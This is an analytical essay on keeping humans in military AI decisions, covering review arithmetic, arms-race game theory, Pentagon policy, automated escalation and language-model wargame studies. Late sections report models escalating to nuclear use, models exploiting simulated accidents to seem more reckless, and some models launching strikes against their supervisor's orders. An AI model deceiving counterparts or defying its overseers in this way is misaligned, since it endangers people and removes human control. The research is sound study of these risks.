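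Ramos still opposes letting machines make such decisions. He thinks autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. That fits the model, since clutter raises p. His broader claim that AI only computes and cannot judge is less persuasive, because a bystander's safety depends on how often the shooter is wrong, and he gives no error rates for soldiers or machines.

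The fact that humans also make mistakes does not settle whether to keep a reviewer. A tired officer may be worse than a machine at finding targets and still improve the result by stopping some of its mistakes, as long as the officer does not delay or veto too many good shots. The model also leaves out a kind of human error that strengthens the case for automation, in which people fire even though the machine's information is correct. Kahn and colleagues count the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as one such error, because the crew of the Vincennes set aside correct information from the ship's Aegis system.

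Ramos suggests reversing the roles so that software checks the person. He thinks software that fused the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. The formula also applies here, with p as the chance that the person is wrong and c as the share of those mistakes that the software flags. Software takes almost no time, so d is close to zero, and even a poor checker would be worth having if it raised few false alarms. This is the strongest case for AI in fast ground combat, and it does not require delegating the decision to fire.

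### Making the check work better

Hawley thinks automation usually increases the need for training, because the operator has to understand how the software decides and when it is likely to fail. Before 2003, Patriot training emphasised rote drills, which left crews as poor at handling the unexpected as the software was. He recommends training on difficult cases that force operators to question the machine. He also thinks soldiers should stay in the job longer, because the Army moves them to new posts before they can become experts.

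*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends qualification standards for people who use AI systems. Its comparison of Airbus and Boeing finds that cockpit design can lead even highly trained pilots into automation bias, so training cannot fully make up for a confusing screen.

The cadets took the adviser's reported reliability into account. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. For comparable members of the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. So information about reliability helps people who know how to use it.

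Longer explanations help less. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw explanations written by a language model relied on the AI more, but much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. People presumably find a wrong answer harder to reject when it comes with a fluent argument.

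Even a confidence score can lead a reviewer toward the machine's answer. Talbert proposes hiding the score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment. A stricter version would also hide the recommendation, but the medical research suggests that this would be slower. The delay would be acceptable when the target is a fixed building, but not when a crew has only 20 seconds to decide.

*Independent data.* A reviewer who uses the same data as the software tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors that come from the software misreading an image, but none that come from an outdated database they both use. If the two kinds are equally common, c, the share of errors caught, is 45 per cent. More time or care would raise it to 50 at most. Catching the rest requires a source outside that database, as the Minab strike showed.

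Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports that, after the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the goal became 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If the 20 soldiers in the exercise shared these equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, without a break. Reducing each person's load to allow five minutes per decision would take 84 people, about four times as many but still a small fraction of the 2,000 who did comparable work in 2003.

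The staff needed for human review is also manageable in a real campaign. At 500 targets a day, the top of Al-Monitor's range for the strikes on Iran after three weeks, half an hour of review per target would take about 32 analysts working eight-hour shifts, or 63 with two independent reviewers per target. A command that gives its reviewers only seconds has therefore probably chosen not to assign enough of them.

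Talbert argues that objecting should be easy, because if it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it, people will mostly approve. He would also have one person find a target and another authorise the strike, with the authoriser stating in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now. He admits that small units may not have enough people for this, that the sentence could become a formality, and that none of this suits a defence that has only seconds to act.

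Hardly anyone publishes c, the share of false targets that reviewers catch, for a military system, though a military could measure it fairly cheaply. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons among real luggage scans to see whether staff notice. A targeting team could do the same with false nominations on a copy of the system that is not connected to any weapon. If reviewers caught 50 out of 100, the true rate would probably be between 40 and 60 per cent. Reviewers who know that some targets are false also have a reason to keep looking, which could raise the rate.

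## The argument from competition

A human check can be worth its cost when a force counts only its own mistakes and missed targets, and still look unaffordable if the enemy has dropped the same check. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Two forces have similar sensors, weapons and software. One requires a person to approve each action and the other does not.
2. Better software shortens every step except the person's decision, which therefore takes up more and more of the total time.
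3. The force without the person acts first, and the other is left deciding about a situation that has already changed.
4. Acting second brings losses, which make the next decision harder.
5. Neither side can be sure that the other will keep its person, and the side that waits to find out may lose the war.

The idea of the person as a speed ceiling comes from the essay in The Cipher Brief, whose author wants people to keep making most defence decisions, except where the gap in speed between attack and defence settles the outcome, starting with cyber defence. Hill and Gerras go further and think AI with the authority to kill is "probably inevitable". They expect small human delays to compound in a force with masses of uncrewed sensors and weapons, because each late decision makes the next one more outdated.

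### How much time the person costs

Let m be the time a machine needs to sense and decide, h the time a person adds, and a the time it takes to act, such as a missile's flight. Removing the person speeds up the cycle by a factor of

(m + h + a) / (m + a)

The times in the table are rough. Some come from examples used earlier, and the cruise missile is an invented case.

| Action | Machine (m) | Person (h) | Acting (a) | Speed-up without the person |
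|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an intruder's connection | 1 s | 6 min | 1 s | 181 times |
| Firing at a supersonic sea-skimmer | 1 s | 15 s | 5 s | 3.5 times |
| Cruise missile strike at 500 km | 10 s | 5 min | 33 min | 1.15 times |

According to an article in The Cipher Brief, human and machine tempos differ by orders of magnitude. That is true of operations on computer networks, where acting takes almost no time, but not of a cruise missile strike, because the missile spends over half an hour in the air whether a person or a machine approves the launch. A 15 per cent gain could still matter against a launcher that is about to drive away.

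The table also assumes one decision at a time. If targets queue for a single reviewer, h grows with the queue.

### What the January strategy claims

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the competitive argument official on 9 January 2026. In his AI strategy (2026) for the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, he wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend.

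He mostly meant speed of adoption. He wanted new commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he told the department's AI office to measure how quickly its leading projects deploy. One of the seven projects, Agent Network, comes close to combat decisions because it develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

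The published strategy does not order anyone to remove human decisions from engagements. A military could adopt new models every month and still have a person approve each strike. But the strategy rewards offices for shortening their cycles, and human review is one of the easier steps to shorten. Other parts of the Pentagon have taken up the slogan. The U.S. Space Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* presents the Air Force department's new plans as building on Hegseth's "Speed Wins" priority.

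### A choice for two players

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, used small payoff tables to study rivals deciding whether to let AI systems design their own successors. The same method works for rivals deciding whether to keep a person in time-critical military decisions, but the payoffs have to change. Speed is an advantage only over a slower opponent, so it cancels out when both sides remove the person.

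Let s be what a force gains, and its rival loses, when it alone removes the person. Let e be the expected harm from the extra errors that follow, including accidental clashes, and assume for simplicity that it falls equally on both sides. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps the person | B removes the person |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the person** | 0, 0 | −s − e, s − e |
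| **A removes the person** | s − e, −s − e | −2e, −2e |

With a large speed advantage and modest errors, say s = 3 and e = 1, the table becomes:

| | B keeps | B removes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **A removes** | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

A and B each do better by removing the person, whatever the other does, so both end up at −2, though both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever e is above zero but smaller than s.

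If the loss from errors (e) is greater than the gain from speed (s), say e = 3 and s = 1, each side does better by keeping a person in the decision whatever the other side does, so neither needs a treaty.

That result assumes that the risks add up. Suppose instead that one automated force is enough to start an accidental war, and that a second makes it no more likely. With s = 1 and e = 3, the payoffs are then:

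| | B keeps | B removes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 0, 0 | −4, −2 |
| **A removes** | −2, −4 | −3, −3 |

Now A should keep the person if B keeps theirs, and remove the person if B removes theirs. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, and it is stable once they reach it, but suspicion can lead both to remove the person, which is worse for each of them. Conitzer compares them to two tenants in a house that may be highly flammable. Neither would light candles alone, but a tenant whose neighbour is already lighting them may as well enjoy some too. He thinks people could start doing this out of habit, having always lit smaller candles safely.

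If automation reduces errors instead of adding to them, e is negative. For example, if an automatic gun shoots down incoming missiles better than a slow crew could, both navies are better off, at least on the open sea. Navies have never needed to negotiate about such guns.

In these terms, Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment means that s is greater than e. The published strategy contains no estimate of either. If he is right and Chinese leaders reach the same conclusion, then in the model both countries face a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is rational for each but leaves both worse off than if both held back.

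He would presumably answer that the United States will stay ahead. He lists American advantages in computing, capital and combat data. If better software gave the United States a further gain of more than 2e when both sides had removed the person, it would prefer that outcome to mutual restraint and would have no reason to offer a deal. The case for racing therefore depends on a lasting lead as well as on speed.

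The incentive to race also depends on how bad leaders think defeat would be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models states racing to build advanced AI and assumes that defeat by a rival is as bad as nuclear war. It acknowledges that this assumption is probably unrealistic and that, without it, racing would look more tempting if the chance of catastrophe were low.

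Calling the problem a prisoner's dilemma assumes particular payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, makes this assumption in a scenario where a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. Of the two models in its example, Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

### What each side can see

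In the stag hunt, the decision turns on what A believes about B. If A thinks there is a chance p that B has already removed the person, A should keep its own as long as

p < 1 − s/e

With s = 1 and e = 3, A should hold back until it is more than two-thirds sure that B has gone ahead. If s rises to 2, that threshold falls to one-third. Reliable information about each other would therefore do a great deal to keep both sides restrained.

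In the prisoner's dilemma, information helps only if the rivalry lasts long enough for cheating to have consequences. Suppose it lasts N years, and that one side cheats unnoticed for k years before the other responds by removing its person too. Cheating pays if

k/N > 2e / (s + e)

With s = 3 and e = 1, the cheat has to go unnoticed for more than half the period, while with s = 9 a fifth is enough. If a single surprise attack could decide the conflict, there may be no later years in which to punish it.

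It is hard to tell from outside whether a weapon needs human approval to fire. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone's approval requirement can change from one day to the next without any visible sign. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes a thought experiment about the Cuban missile crisis by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. If American ships had carried weapons that would automatically fire on any vessel crossing the blockade line, Moscow might have backed off, but only if it believed that the weapons were really automatic and not a bluff. Proving that a human must approve each attack is at least as hard, since a country could require approval in peacetime and plan to switch to automatic fire on the first day of a war.

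Inspecting the software would not solve the problem either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Checking whether a person must approve a launch is simpler, but nobody has a good way to do it remotely.

Despite this, the United States and China have agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). This may have been possible without inspections because, in the model, a mistaken nuclear launch is so damaging that each side does better to leave the decision to a human, whatever the other does. That may not hold for every state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)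 notes that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

### Does the faster side win?

The number of targets a force can strike in a day is limited by how many it can approve, how many its aircraft and launchers can reach, and how many it has munitions for, whichever is smallest. Suppose staff approve 300 targets a day and the force has munitions for 200. Removing the reviewers might raise approvals to 3,000, but the force would still strike 200. Ukraine's Patriot crews ran into this kind of limit when interceptors ran short. The Israeli air force had the opposite problem in Gaza in 2014 and 2021, when it ran out of targets before it ran out of bombs.

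In a long war, a shortage of munitions is likely to limit a force before slow decisions do. In the opening hours, magazines are full, so decision speed is more likely to be the limit. The competitive argument is therefore strongest for a short, sudden war between well-stocked forces.

Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, point to the 1991 Gulf War, often remembered as a triumph of precision. Congress's auditors found that the coalition used an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed. Today's weapons are more accurate, so the tonnage figures are out of date, but volume clearly mattered. Abou-Elias and Hartung, who work for an institute that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, also recall General William Westmoreland's prediction that electronic sensors would transform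 the battlefield in Vietnam, where the Viet Cong found fairly simple countermeasures. In Iraq and Afghanistan, networked and precise weapons did not achieve Washington's political goals.

The examples show that winning engagements faster is different from winning a war, and the case for removing the person from the decision is only about engagements. An advocate of speed could still fairly reply that losing battles would not have helped either.

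Boyd's theory supports the case for speed less than its admirers suggest. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) applies his OODA loop and points out that an enemy who attacks a force's observation or orientation can cause it to make catastrophic decisions. A machine that decides once a second and mistakes decoys for launchers could waste 15 missiles in the time a person takes to decide whether to fire one. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues similarly that targeting software may give wrong answers with high confidence outside the conditions it was trained in. An enemy who knows this has a reason to create conditions the software wasn't trained for.

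Watson, who teaches at a Pentagon-funded centre in Hawaii, agrees with much of the case for speed. In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, she argues that military advantage is moving from the size of arsenals to the pace of decisions. But her test is "who can decide faster without losing control", and the requirement to keep control makes her position quite different from "speed wins". She also wants forces to be able to slow down on purpose.

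### What Chinese officers write

According to an article in The Cipher Brief, adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States is. The public evidence on China is mixed. The Chinese military calls the kind of war it is preparing for "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a Chinese study, translated by a US Air Force think tank, that calls intelligentized air combat inevitable and describes clusters of uncrewed aircraft under AI decision systems.

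Official writing on command is more cautious. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, published from 2018 to mid-2026. The number of articles explicitly giving a human commander the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share giving commanders the final say rose only slightly, from about 5 to 6 per cent.

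Rong and Hu (2025) recognise the competitive problem in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. They ask whether an AI as capable as a human should have the authority to fire. They write that withholding this authority would sharply reduce the AI's value as a deterrent, while granting it would make human life depend on machines. They also worry that AI will favour the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence, and that people may be unable to control a system smarter than they are. They conclude that AI must stay under human control. Hu was a major general and designed the Chinese military's first large computer wargame, so these worries come partly from a military insider.

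Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found, across about 370 articles from 2023, similar concerns about bad data, loss of control and unintended escalation, but also continuing enthusiasm for AI. In June 2026, PLA Daily said that AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear was a "severe threat" to the military, according to the South China Morning Post.

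This evidence does not prove that China would keep a person in the loop in a war. PLA Daily prints what the leadership authorises, and a reassuring article does not commit the leadership to anything. Lim also describes a motive for automation that has little to do with speed. Purges have left the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, with two of its seven members. American researchers who studied thousands of Chinese procurement requests think that leaders may turn to AI to make up for officers they consider weak and do not fully trust. If that is the motive, American restraint would not change it.

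The purges may also make China's military AI worse. Frightened officers have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and Lim points out that software built on their reports would reproduce the exaggeration. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those for targeting and tracking submarines, would be affected much less. China could therefore be a formidable rival in fast engagements but still do poorly at the campaign planning that AI is supposed to improve.

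### Allies and the opening exchange

A common reply to the competitive argument is that restraint has benefits the payoff tables leave out, such as allies' willingness to share bases, radars and data with a force whose decisions they trust. Watson adds that deterrence works better if adversaries understand who decides and who could escalate. Abou-Elias and Hartung criticise the January strategy for giving no detailed guidance on the laws of war or on coordinating with allies.

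One reply is that allies and a good reputation help only a force that survives the opening exchange. This is a serious point, especially for ships and air bases within range of large missile forces. But it mostly supports automatic defence against incoming weapons, which navies already have. It supports automatic attack only if the force must strike before it can be struck, and a force can reduce that pressure by dispersing its aircraft, hiding its launchers and hardening its bases. These measures reduce s without increasing e. Allies also provide many of the bases and radars that the force needs in the first hour, so their trust helps it survive.

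ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes, as a compromise, a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the engagement. The rule would exempt defences against incoming munitions, and commanders could waive it. ARI concedes that the delay would be a disadvantage against a rival without one. It would lengthen the automated cycle for the cruise missile in the table by a quarter of one per cent. A drone flying at 120 km/h would cover about 170 metres in five seconds.

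The evidence for the figure comes mainly from drivers taking back control of automated cars, who need at least three seconds to understand the situation and gain little from more than about seven. ARI also cites the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 as a case where the operator had less than ten seconds, but British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute. Five seconds is enough to notice something badly wrong on a screen, but far too little to check a target file.

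### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's announcement of an Autonomous Warfare Command in September is the largest institutional result of the argument so far. He presented it as an answer to a procurement system that lags behind the battlefield. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he said Ukraine showed the need for a system built to adapt. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Army Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat.

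An interim team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, on leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, runs the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Hegseth also commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, and named Elon Musk and Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey among its directors. Musk's and Luckey's companies sell AI or autonomous weapons to the Pentagon, so both men stand to gain if the Pentagon decides to move faster.

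Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a timetable dated 30 November:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Guidance to the armed forces, including on robotics careers |
| 31 December 2026 | Talks with Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nomination of a four-star commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Initial operational capability |

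The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and to win "the cost exchange". As Vincent quotes it, the mission does not mention removing people from decisions to fire. But a force with far more drones than operators will have to decide what each operator approves, and that question would become more urgent if the command succeeded in buying drones.

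According to the National Law Review, the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its commander. The budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation. A Senate defence bill would set up a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with more limited powers, but the House has no matching provision. Meanwhile, on 1 October, the Army's acting secretary ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and faster delivery of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028.

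Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December that support in the annual defence bill was uncertain. West and Strasiser allow for that in their memo, writing that if Congress does not legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

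## How automated forces could escalate a conflict

A military that takes people out of decisions to gain speed may face an opponent that has done the same. Each side's software then reacts to the other's, and neither side can test how the two will interact beforehand because both keep their rules for firing secret.

### One shot and the replies to it

Suppose that countries A and B patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats and drones, and both have authorised their machines to fire back when attacked. An invented clash could go like this:

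1. One of A's drones loses its satellite signal and drifts towards one of B's boats.
2. The boat's software classes the approach as an attack, and the boat shoots the drone down.
3. A's network records a hostile shot and its origin. Its rules allow return fire, so it launches a missile at the boat.
4. B's ships shoot down the missile and fire at its launcher. Their software also reclassifies all of A's other vessels nearby as hostile.
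5. Officers on both sides receive their first alert, and each sees an attack by the other.

At 20 seconds per reply, the first four steps take about a minute. Only the satellite receiver failed. Every later step followed approved rules, each of which looks reasonable by itself. A sailor on watch at step 2 might have called A on the radio or waited to see whether the drone turned away.

Whether such a clash grows or dies out depends on how many hostile acts each one provokes. Let a be the average number of hostile acts that A's forces automatically commit in reply to each one by B's, and b the reverse. A full exchange, with one reply from each side, multiplies the number of hostile acts by a × b. If a and b are both 1.5, the product is 2.25. After six exchanges, or four minutes, one shot has then grown to about 130 in a single round. If the product is below 1, the clash dies out.

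Either side can therefore stop the growth alone, as long as the other does not step up its replies. If A cuts its average reply from 1.5 to 0.5 and B stays at 1.5, the product falls to 0.75, but it would rise above 1 again if B's average went above 2. If A's automatic weapons are allowed to shoot down incoming missiles but not to fire at launchers, a is close to zero, and the product stays small even if B replies much more heavily. However, A's ships must then survive B's next salvo while an officer decides whether to hit back.

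People had time to hold back in March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile that crossed more than 100 km of Pakistani territory in a few minutes before coming down. Pakistan tracked it, held its fire and demanded an explanation. An automated system programmed to retaliate against any missile crossing the border would have struck back. India admitted the mistake two days later and eventually dismissed three air force officers.

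### Flash wars and the 2010 crash

Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, calls a runaway exchange between automated forces a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared it to stock trading, where automated traders have caused "flash crashes" and people cannot intervene in milliseconds.

The best-known flash crash happened on 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The contract's price fell more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28.

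At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, but most were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the market losses at about $1 trillion. It wants militaries to build safeguards like the circuit breakers that stock markets afterwards added for individual shares.

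The program that started the selling worked as designed, as did the boats in the strait. But an exchange can halt every trader at once, and nobody has that power over two navies. CNAS (2018), summarising an article by Scharre, points out that battlefields lack such fail-safes. The exchanges could also undo some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades after the crash, which isn't possible once a ship has been sunk.

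Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Missiles take seconds or minutes to arrive, launchers run out of ammunition, and only forces within range can join in. A single price connects every trader in a market, but a clash in one strait involves a base elsewhere only if somebody has connected the two. The analogy fits best in computer networks, where Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI, and next best for dense groups of drones at close range. Leaders would normally still have to order more forces into a clash at sea for it to become a war.

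### Rare errors in large numbers

Even a very reliable system will probably make a mistake if it meets the other side often enough. If p is the chance of a mistaken reply in one encounter, the chance of at least one in n encounters is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each encounter independently carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, then 100 encounters a day for 300 days would bring a 95 per cent chance of at least one mistake, and three mistakes on average.

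The formula treats each encounter as independent, but copies of the same software tend to fail under the same conditions. Suppose the software is almost perfect on ordinary days, but on one day in 1,000 some unusual radar condition makes it misjudge a tenth of its encounters. The average error rate is still 1 in 10,000. The chance of any mistake during the 300 days drops to 26 per cent, but a bad day would cause about ten mistaken attacks. The other side would find it much harder to believe that ten attacks in one day were accidental.

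Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. If both sides lower their thresholds for firing after a first clash, and the error rate rises to 1 in 500 encounters, the chance of another mistake within the next 100 goes from 1 to 18 per cent.

Nobody would know that the error rate was 1 in 10,000. To be 95 per cent confident that it is no higher, testers would need about 30,000 realistic encounters without an error. They would also have to guess how the enemy's systems would behave, because they don't have the enemy's software.

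Most mistaken shots would not start a war, just as the Indian missile did not. The arithmetic is still a reason to plan for the first mistake, including a way to tell the other side quickly that the shot was a mistake.

### Wargames with people in them

RAND, an American research organisation that works largely for the Pentagon, ran a wargame for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which human players used crewed and uncrewed forces in a conventional conflict. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

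This was one exploratory game, so it shows that the mechanism can arise among people trying to manage a crisis, but not how often it would. The players' use of autonomy as a signal is worrying because an opponent can rarely check whether autonomy is switched on. A side could therefore accept the danger of automatic fire without gaining any deterrence.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* raises the related concern that defence planners could rely on brittle recommendations whose reasoning they cannot see. Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, found that deterrence rarely fails mainly because of a single technology, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies aggravate an existing problem at once. By that account, automation is more likely to worsen an existing crisis than to start one.

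### What language models did in 2024

Researchers have also run experiments in which language models play the leaders in a conflict. The results are relevant to the advice that software might give a commander or a president, but hardly to a ship's automatic gun, which contains no language model.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which the same language model played eight imaginary nations over 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, which the researchers scored for severity from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios.

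All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree in any scenario. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 even when the game began without a conflict. In that scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. GPT-4-Base, a version not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, chose nuclear attacks 7 per cent of the time, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers had given some nations conflicting aims and describe the work as a proof of concept.

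The other main study of that year, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared 48 teams made up of 214 national security experts with teams simulated by three versions of ChatGPT. In the game, an American carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players first recommend rules for a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and players decide how to respond.

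The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but the newer models resembled the experts less. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Real advisers with such different views would surely have disagreed, so a simulated team is a poor substitute for a real one.

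In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied that users can easily control these tendencies. They repeated part of the eight-nation game with a small model, Mistral 7B. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48 per cent.

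They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. However, they tested only one model and did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. If 50 words can make a model less aggressive, a worried staff officer's prompt could presumably make it more aggressive.

### Whether newer models behave differently

The most elaborate simulation so far is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), where three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action at the same time, and the action did not have to match the intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed the accident only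 to that model.

Each model took a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows how often it crossed each threshold.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% (once) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% (twice) |

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war in two games, both times through an accident generated by the simulation. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, but the simulation turned each into full nuclear war. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. The models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents by letting the opponent think them more reckless than they were. Such behaviour would defeat any plan that relied on each side admitting its mistakes.

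In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the scenario. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

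Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much lower rates with a simpler test. They put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight recent models as multiple-choice questions, varied the country and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use itself in under 2 per cent.

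When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions and mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers for 24 per cent. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear answers by up to eight percentage points. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommend a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese. A model whose advice depends on language or chance is a weak basis for a nuclear decision, even if its advice is cautious on average.

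It is therefore unclear whether newer models are more restrained. They seldom chose nuclear use when asked a single question but often did in a long game they could lose, and none of these studies tested old and new models on the same game. In the simulations that *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reviews, stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger, and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Developers have since replaced even the 2026 models with more capable ones. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players for comparison, so their results do not show whether people would have done better.

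### When automatic defence calms a crisis

The case for automation starts from the fear of losing one's forces in a surprise attack. Suppose a leader thinks there is a chance p that the enemy is about to strike. Waiting costs D if the enemy does strike, and striking first costs W for certain. The leader is better off striking first if

p > W / D

If D is 100 and W is 40, the leader strikes once the chance of an attack exceeds 40 per cent. If automatic guns and interceptors around the country's own bases halve D, the damage from a surprise attack, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. The leader is then more willing to wait, so a false alarm is less likely to start a war.

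A shield over the whole country would also halve the damage from the enemy's retaliation. D would fall to 50 and W to 20, returning the threshold to 40 per cent. The United States and the Soviet Union used similar reasoning in 1972, when they agreed to ban nationwide missile defences but allow small ones around a capital or a missile field.

Air defences have to react quickly, but by stopping an attack they can also give leaders more time to decide whether to retaliate. On the night of 13 April 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel, the United States and several other countries shot down nearly all of them, using pilots as well as highly automated batteries. Israel's leaders then took five days to decide on a small retaliatory strike. Had the attack killed hundreds of people, they would have been under much more pressure to hit back at once. The defence did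 not settle the conflict, and the two countries went to war in June 2025.

This argument is persuasive for weapons that only shoot down other weapons, and it fits the arithmetic of replies, in which interception keeps *a* near zero. It does not extend to automatic fire at launchers, and it depends on the defence rarely hitting an airliner or a friendly aircraft.

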